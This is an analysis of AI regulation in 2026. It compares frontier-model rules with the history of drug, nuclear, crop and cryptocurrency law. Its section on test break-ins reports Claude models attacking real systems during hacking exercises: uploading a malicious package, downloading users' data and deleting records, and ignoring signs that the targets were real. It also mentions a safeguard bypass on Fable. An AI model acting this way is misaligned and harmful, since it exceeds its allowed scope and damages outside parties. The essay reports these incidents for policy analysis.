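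Many people also distrust those who would write or follow AI rules. In the Pew survey covered by The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. Distrust of officials helped make European rules on genetically modified crops stricter, so such distrust need not weaken the demand for regulation.

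### Break-ins during tests and flaws in cryptography

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three similar incidents. It disclosed a fourth in September, after searching about 481 million records of its models' work.

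All four happened during exercises in which a model must break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
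- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models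 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

The harm was real but limited to computer systems and data. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid what they did, worked together or had goals beyond their tasks, and it has engaged METR, an independent AI evaluator, to investigate. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly the models could behave, and it could not find a single root cause. Like the reactor accident in the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, these incidents were alarming mainly because of what they revealed. The breaches led some political and technology leaders to renew calls for restrictions.

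On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The statement reports no attacks using the weaknesses, so the known burden so far is having to replace old systems sooner.

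The discovery does not meet Birkland's narrow definition of a focusing event, because the harm is still hypothetical and officials knew about it before the public did. The break-ins come closer, but they had no victim like a child poisoned by Elixir Sulfanilamide. AI still scores "yes" by the looser standard used for the older cases, because members of Congress had introduced bills on frontier models by the end of the summer. The nearest precedent is the 2021 leak of Facebook's documents, which also revealed a possible danger without a sudden disaster.

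### Who gains, who pays and who spent money

In Wilson's terms, strict rules on frontier models are a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers and their investors would bear most of the cost of protecting everyone else. AI differs from the usual pattern because some of the industry's money is spent on supporting regulation.

The largest group on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million of election spending by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups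 that favour safeguards or want to curb the industry's power.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups campaigned against 11 politicians close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost.

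It is hard to tell from these results whether voters rewarded support for AI rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats, so a candidate's party explains most of the results at least as well. The June primary for a House seat in New York is a better test because the candidates were all Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

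White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's losses have made it less able to frighten politicians. The same may be true of the AI industry, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

### Opposition to data centres

Most people who might benefit from AI safety rules have little reason to organise, but people who live near a planned data centre have much more, because they expect noise, higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

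Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Most Republican voters also opposed a new one in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

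Local governments can slow AI by blocking data centers, much as a Long Island county helped stop the Shoreham nuclear plant. But blocking a data center does not make a developer show that a model is safe, and the company can build elsewhere. Campaigns against data centers could lead to strict rules on land and electricity without regulating the models.

### Why developers ask for mandatory testing

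An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced AI systems. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace frontier AI development. Companies could have sincere or self-serving reasons for such requests.

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. If every developer must do the same tests, none loses customers this way, so a company that wants to be careful has a good reason to ask for a law. The OpenAI executive made a similar point: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Anthropic's conduct somewhat supports this explanation. It published the record of its most embarrassing incident and spent heavily on candidates who favour rules that would bind it.

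Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* offers a more cynical explanation, that leading companies can gain legitimacy from the government and keep out competitors by helping to design the process. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public, want to convince investors that they are growing and governments that their models are safe. Government tests could help with both. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks some AI leaders want rules that do not do "too much".

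A company can fear its product and still profit from a rule, so the two explanations are compatible. A stronger test of sincerity is whether the company supports rules that would hurt it, such as strict liability for damage or a regulator with the power to reject its model. Anthropic's support for pacing partly meets this test, although a slower race would also help companies that are already ahead. The case for OpenAI's sincerity is weaker because its president helped fund the campaign for light regulation, though with his own money.

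The split among AI companies over regulation matters more than their motives for predicting whether rules will pass. Congress faced a mostly hostile drug industry in the 1930s, but today it can find a large AI company on either side. Motives matter more for what the rules contain, since a self-interested leading company would probably support tests it can easily afford and oppose broad liability.

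### Many users with little to lose

AI clearly fails the "few users" condition. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49 per cent used AI chatbots and 44 per cent used ChatGPT. The threshold for the older cases was 1 per cent.

But in those cases, the number of users mattered less than what they would lose under a rule. If a government required approval only for new frontier models, people could keep using the current ones, much as patients kept most existing medicines after 1938. They would wait longer for better models, but few people protest the delay of a product they have never tried. Businesses that had planned around the next model might object more strongly. Withdrawing a current model would be more like closing a social network, because users would lose something they already have.

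### Where a government could stop AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop them, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. When a company runs a model on its own computers, a government can order the company to delay or withdraw it. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access.

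The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Several compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because a government that controls the scarce input can limit who makes the product. The comparison is limited because AI has uses across the whole economy and its development is harder to detect.

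Models that anyone can download have no such control point after release. A user can run a copy without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall every copy. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released such models. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so restricting chips does less to limit its use.

Control over frontier models may therefore only delay the spread of their dangerous abilities. If downloadable models matched a restricted model after nine months, requiring approval before release would keep its dangerous abilities scarce for nine months at most. That delay could still be very useful. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace the weakened cryptography in their own systems within about seven months, and other organisations could use the same period to protect theirs.

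### Rivalry with China

International rivalry varied widely across the older cases. It helped open nuclear power to private companies in 1954 but had little to do with American drug law. Rivalry over genetically modified crops was mostly about trade, while rivalry over cryptocurrency was about control over money.

Competition with China puts much more pressure on AI policy. Opponents of regulation say delaying American models helps Chinese developers. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can even increase the danger in such a race, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

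Rivalry makes long delays harder to defend, but it can strengthen the case for government testing and secrecy. The 1954 law required a licence for every reactor even though Congress was trying to speed up the industry. A government that sees AI as a strategic weapon may want to know what a model can do before foreigners get access to it.

### AI's scores

| Factor | AI's score | Main reason | Closest older case |
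|---|---|---|---|
| Large hazard | Yes, based on officials' fears | Possible help with biological or chemical attacks; no mass deaths so far | Nuclear power in the 1950s |
| Dreaded and unfamiliar | Probably dreaded; partly unfamiliar | Widespread fear of catastrophe, but half of adults use chatbots | Nuclear power in the 2013 survey |
| Event with a bill ready | Yes, but with little visible harm | Break-ins during tests, with bills already in Congress | Social media in 2021 |
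| Weak opposition | Partly | AI companies and donors fund both sides | Cryptocurrency in the US |
| Few users | No | 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots | Social media |
| Control point | Yes for new frontier models; no for downloaded ones | Few developers and chip suppliers, but copies spread freely | Cryptocurrency, where regulators can stop an exchange but not the Bitcoin network |
| Existing category | Partly | Export law reached some models, but no agency has general authority over them | Modified crops in the US |
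| Rivalry (added for AI) | Strong | Competition with China | Nuclear power in 1954 |

The simple rule from the older cases therefore predicts that new frontier models will require approval before release. They have a control point, and the requirement would take little away from existing users, although delays could cost developers a lot. The rule correctly predicted only three of the six further cases, so its prediction here is weak evidence.

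### Whether AI needs several scores

This table treats AI as one technology, but it is many. A program that reads X-rays, a chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to every night and a model that finds flaws in cryptography differ in their dangers, users and regulators. The table below scores five kinds of AI on the two most useful factors and on whether each falls into an existing category that requires approval.

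| Kind of AI | Control point | Would strict rules take much from current users? | Existing category that requires approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model on its developer's computers | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot already in wide use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that people have downloaded | No | Yes | No |
| New AI medical device | Yes | No | Yes, for many devices |
| New data centre | Yes | No | Often, through local planning rules |

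The objection is largely right. Gene technology also needed more than one score, since Europeans accepted insulin from modified bacteria but rejected modified soya. But separate scores do not remove the difficulty for frontier models, because a single model can write essays, advise patients and attack computers. A regulator that examines each use separately could miss a danger in the model itself, and one that examines the model has to judge uses nobody has thought of yet.

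## What form AI regulation is taking

In the summer of 2026, American officials decided when the public could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no American statute requires approval for AI models. The laws in Europe and the American states are milder. Most let developers release frontier models without prior approval but require developers to document the risks.

### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

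In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Information reports that the company shared it with selected partners instead of the public. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some models before their release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered their models since 2024.

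Mythos made officials consider going further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause stating that it did not create a mandatory licence.

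Trump signed that version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out its four steps.

1. Agencies write a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
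4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, not to the public. Just Security points out that the order doesn't limit how long partners may have exclusive access to the model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of the company, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

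*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and use the model as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

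On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that, as a condition, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

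At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company said such a process should not become the long-term default (Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). On 8 July the government agreed to a general release, which took place the next day.

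The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by early August and briefed selected companies, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials may add them later.

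### Why critics call this licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government sets a standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "voluntary" request has good reason to expect trouble if it refuses.

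Conservatives and libertarians have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer, who advocates light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, apparently including the officials who grant approval, knows what a company must do to get it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models may need licences, but calls this the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

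The administration says the reviews are voluntary. Officials say the framework is secret because it concerns national security and is still changing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order to Anthropic had not needed a review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort. The June order does not legally contradict the export controls, because its clause against licensing means only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and the Commerce Department used a different law.

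Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of its participants (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but had to list them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of them are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared to use a model before release. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still clearing early users two months after GPT-5.6 came out.

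"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to the leading closed models in June and July, but it is harder to say how far it applies now. The list does not show whether the government has refused anyone, and companies with less advanced models are probably outside the framework. The public also has fewer ways to find out, because officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the order was being put into effect (Gizmodo).

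### How export law reached an AI model

Congress never gave an agency general authority over AI models. But export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, and the department can do so for a single company by private letter, with immediate effect. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Once officials treated the two models as exports, the models went from facing almost no federal rules to needing a licence in one evening. The FDA had likewise used an existing tobacco law to require approval for e-cigarettes.

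Export law also covers some transactions inside the United States. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees because of this rule.

The difficulty is that ordinary users never receive the technology. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on those computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality.

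The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on millions of answers from an American one, so access may eventually give away much of the technology. It could also cite Rozenshtein's point that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology, but that would justify blocking those answers rather than the whole model. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

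The legal case for the order looks weak, but the order still worked because breaking export rules can be a crime, so a company has to comply before it sues. A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls lasted less than three weeks, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed standards for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 and can order a model off the market.

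The high-risk rules were also due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

| Law | Step on the precaution scale | Main requirement |
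|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 3 | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, from 2027 and 2028 | 2 for most; 4 where an outside body must certify the product | Meet standards on data, accuracy and human oversight |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | 5 | No sale or use |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 1 to 2 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days |
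| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 1 to 2 | Much the same, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 2 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| China's filing rules, since 2023 | 4 in practice | Pass a content assessment before offering a chatbot to the public |

The three state laws apply mainly to the largest developers. They mostly require companies to write down their own safety rules and follow them, and none lets an official stop a release. Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024, and New York dropped the ban from its final law.

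In China, a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted its "filing", so the procedure amounts to prior approval, although its name suggests step 3. The rules cover services that could influence public opinion and exempt models that a company uses only internally. They are strict, but they mainly target what chatbots tell people, especially about politics, rather than the catastrophes that worry American officials.

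### Rules for uses and for children

Rules for frontier models apply to a system because of what it might be able to do. Rules for uses depend on what the system is used for, so a small, cheap program that sorts job applications can face stricter European standards than a much more capable chatbot. Children's rules depend on the user's age.

New York's chatbot law, signed in October 2026, bars companies from offering twelve kinds of unsafe feature to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. According to Bot Mutiny, the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine and to plan for conversations about suicide.

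The children's laws are often stricter than the frontier laws, but they are less precautionary in one respect. They followed deaths that parents blamed on chatbots, while the frontier laws address disasters that have not happened. Legislators also find the children's laws easier to write. A ban on chatbots flirting with 13-year-olds, for example, requires no forecast and no test of the model's hidden abilities, and few adults would mind losing the feature.

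### What an approval test would measure

A company tests a drug for a specific disease, and the FDA reviews the evidence to decide whether the benefits exceed the risks. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable single use to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June that independent testers test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

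Hacking is the easiest of these to test. A model either breaks into a target computer or it doesn't, and using a copy as the target hurts nobody. Just Security argues that the government therefore already has the basis for a binding rule on hacking, and that a voluntary rule cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder, since nobody can ethically run the full experiment.

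A regulator would also need to decide what standard a model must meet, and the dispute over Fable shows how much this choice matters. If the standard is whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack, it doesn't matter what other models can do. Anthropic had a good defence under a standard based on how much danger a model adds, because rival models could reportedly find the same flaws. But under a purely comparative standard, a long series of models could all pass even if each was slightly more dangerous than the last.

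A regulator that knows what it wants from chatbots can set numerical pass marks, as China has done. China's published standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

Pass marks like these would be far too low for catastrophic misuse. After *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

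Attackers can also try repeatedly. Anthropic's new filters for Fable, which CAISI tested before the model returned, block the reported techniques 99.9 per cent of the time, according to CyberScoop. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The real chance should be lower because a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account, but this requires monitoring users after release, which testing before release cannot replace.

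### Updates and public weights

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers retrain AI models, change their instructions and adjust their filters, and customers connect them to new tools. If every update needed a new approval, including the filters that let Fable return, companies would be slow to fix faults as well as to add features.

American regulators have partly solved the problem of AI products that change after approval in the case of medical devices. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and can then make those changes without applying again. This works well for a program that reads X-rays, because its intended function is clear, but developers of frontier models often cannot predict what a new round of training will enable a model to do. For these models, a regulator could instead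 repeat a short set of tests after each major change and require a full review only if the model's dangerous abilities had grown.

Models with public weights are harder to regulate, because a regulator can reverse a mistake about a model like Fable but cannot recall downloaded copies. A mistaken release does more damage if it can't be undone, so by the earlier calculation for the two kinds of error, the regulator should block permanent releases at a lower probability of harm. Approval before release would therefore be most useful for open models, but the August framework leaves them out.

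One reason to exempt open models is that they are still less capable than the best closed ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes an administration worried about losing the technology race to China, and American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. The exemption makes sense while open models stay well below the dangerous threshold, but would make little sense if one reached it.

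### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote *Reputation and Power*, and Carson Ezell examined these problems in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a government licence that a company can get only after carrying out a minimum of experiments. They doubt that the drug model would suit frontier AI without changes.

One of their doubts is that the product is hard to define. Another is that nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are, whereas researchers can use a drug trial to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Harm may also spread from one system or user to others, while a bad pill mostly harms the person who takes it. Many companies also share responsibility for an AI product, since one may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

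They reply that regulators can learn. Milder rules could produce the evidence and testing methods that an approval system needs, and approval could follow if those methods improved enough. American drug law supports this view, since companies had to notify the FDA for 24 years before they had to wait for its approval. But each requirement became law only after a disaster, and waiting is riskier if the first AI disaster could be much larger than thalidomide.

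The James Madison Institute warns that any official power to hold back models will become a political tool for whoever wins the next election. Better tests would not solve that problem. The Anthropic case makes the worry hard to dismiss, because the administration was already in a legal fight with the company when it imposed the controls. Amodei supports a power to block dangerous models, but he also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A published standard and a right of appeal would help, but the present system seems to have neither.

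### Limits in American law

A US system for approving AI would probably need a new statute. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory AI permit system that Congress had not authorised.

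Free speech law might limit what even a statute could require. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state that licenses films must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to ban one, and prove there that the film is not protected speech. That puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug law puts it on the manufacturer. If the same rule covered AI models, Congress could still require tests and a short wait before release, but a developer might not have to prove that its model was safe.

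Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Judges would probably be more willing to accept a licensing requirement based on a model's ability to break into computers than one based on the opinions it expresses. Publishing a model's weights might get more protection than selling access to the model, since publication looks more like traditional speech.

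### Which older regimes AI law resembles

The federal reviews most resemble the regulation of nuclear power in the 1950s. In both cases, the government promoted a strategic industry while checking its safety, dealt with a handful of companies and kept much of the evidence secret. But nuclear licensing was governed by statute from the beginning and required public hearings from 1957. The order to Anthropic is closer to the SEC's lawsuits over cryptocurrency, because officials applied an old legal category to one company at a time, leaving the others to guess the rules.

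California's and New York's frontier AI laws resemble the 1906 drug act, which punished false labels but required no tests. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, like the audits in Illinois, are closer to the Digital Services Act, under which large platforms study their own risks and outsiders check the work. Europe's high-risk rules mostly work like American car safety rules, in that manufacturers certify their own products. Laws on children's use of chatbots follow the newer social media laws and will face the same difficulty in checking ages.

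China's filing system is the closest to drug approval in procedure, but its purpose is more like that of the country's cryptocurrency ban, which protected state control. Elsewhere, developers do not yet have to prove to a regulator that a general-purpose model meets a published safety standard before they release it.

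## When stricter AI rules are likely

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China adopted a strict rule for chatbots within eight months and the EU passed its AI Act within 19 months, but the United States still has no AI statute at step 3 or above on the precaution scale. This timing is within the range for older technologies. Governments wrote strict rules for some of them years before they went on sale, and took decades to write them for others.

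### From first sale to first strict rule

The table shows the time from first commercial use to the adoption of the first binding rule at step 3 or above. A negative number means the rule came first.

| Technology and place | First commercial use | First binding rule at step 3 or above | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, US | 1899, aspirin | June 1938, notice before sale | 39 |
| Nuclear power, US | December 1957, first full-scale power station | August 1954, licences | −3 |
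| Modified crops, US | May 1994, a slow-softening tomato | June 1987, permits for some crops | −7 |
| Modified crops, EU | February 1996, tomato purée | April 1990, approval before release | −6 |
| Social media, Australia | February 2004, Facebook | November 2024, no accounts for under-16s | 21 |
| Social media, US and EU | February 2004, Facebook | None | Almost 23 so far |
| Cryptocurrency, US | January 2009, bitcoin | July 2025, licences for stablecoin issuers | 16.5 |
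| Cryptocurrency, EU | January 2009, bitcoin | May 2023, licences for exchanges | 14 |
| Cryptocurrency, China | January 2009, bitcoin | September 2017, ban on exchanges and token sales | 9 |
| AI, China | November 2022, ChatGPT | July 2023, assessment before release | 0.6 |
| AI, EU | November 2022, ChatGPT | June 2024, AI Act | 1.5 |
| AI, US | November 2022, ChatGPT | No statute | 4 so far |

Governments regulated nuclear power and modified crops before either had customers, largely because they were already involved in the research. The American government owned the reactor fuel, and gene researchers had asked for restrictions on their own experiments. Rules for modified crops came before sales in the United States too, but they turned out much milder than European ones, so early rules are not necessarily strict.

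The choice of starting date changes these figures greatly. Sulfa drugs, the kind involved in the 1937 deaths, had been on the American market for only about two years when Congress acted. Counting from 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity, changes nuclear power's lag from −3 to about +3. But if the original starting date is kept and the 1946 ban on private reactors counts as the first strict rule, the lag is −11. European crops go from −6 to +8 when counted from the arrival of bacterial insulin in 1982. For AI, counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier language model, would add about two and a half years.

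The eight completed lags for the older technologies vary too much for an average to be useful as a forecast. Their median is 11.5 years, which would put strict AI rules in 2034, but the shortest lag would put them in 2015 and the longest in 2061.

### From a shock to a law

| Triggering event | Law that followed | Step | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, October 1937 | US drug act, June 1938 | 3 | 8 months |
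| Thalidomide warning, November 1961 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 4 | 11 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | German nuclear phase-out, April 2002 | 5 | 16 years |
| Mad cow announcement, March 1996 | New EU rules on modified food, September 2003 | 4 | 7.5 years |
| Libra announcement, June 2019 | EU cryptocurrency regulation, May 2023 | 3 to 4 | 4 years |
| Facebook documents, September 2021 | EU Digital Services Act, October 2022 | 2 | 13 months |
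| FTX collapse, November 2022 | US stablecoin law, July 2025 | 4 | 32 months |
| AI break-ins during tests, July 2026 | None | – | Over 4 months so far |

Legislators already had detailed bills before the Elixir deaths, the thalidomide warning, the Facebook leak and the collapse of FTX, and the laws that followed took 8 to 32 months. The other laws took 4 to 16 years. If the break-ins of July 2026 are AI's triggering event, a wait of 8 to 32 months would put a federal law between March 2027 and March 2029.

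That range is probably too optimistic about whether a law will pass at all, because every completed row describes an event that led to a law. The break-ins also did little visible harm.

### What is before Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026). That would leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills and 11 short of overriding a veto. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass by 3 January, as with the cryptocurrency bill.

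| Proposal | What it would do | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development; later require approval before release | 5, then 4 | Introduced September 2026 |
| Separate ban on AI that builds better AI | Stop such work until people can control it better | 5 for that work | Proposed |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban self-improving models until an agency approves them; license training and release | 4 to 5 | Announced September 2026 |
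| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders; override some state laws | 2 | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut models down; let officials order it | 2 | Introduced July 2026 |
| GUARDRAILS Act | Cancel the president's 2025 order against state AI laws | No rule of its own | Introduced |

The superintelligence bill written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who break its bans, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Once a new federal department had written its rules, developers would need final approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

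The bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. As written, the bill could therefore take current chatbots away from about half of American adults. No democracy did anything comparable with the five older technologies, and this version of the bill looks unlikely to pass.

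Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. This bill would be easier to pass than the larger one because users would lose nothing they have now, but developers would lose a lot. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. The ban's scope is also unclear. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix training code is already using AI to build better AI, and the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

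Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to nuclear licensing, because a company would need permission both to train a model and to deploy it. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would also place independent auditors inside every frontier lab.

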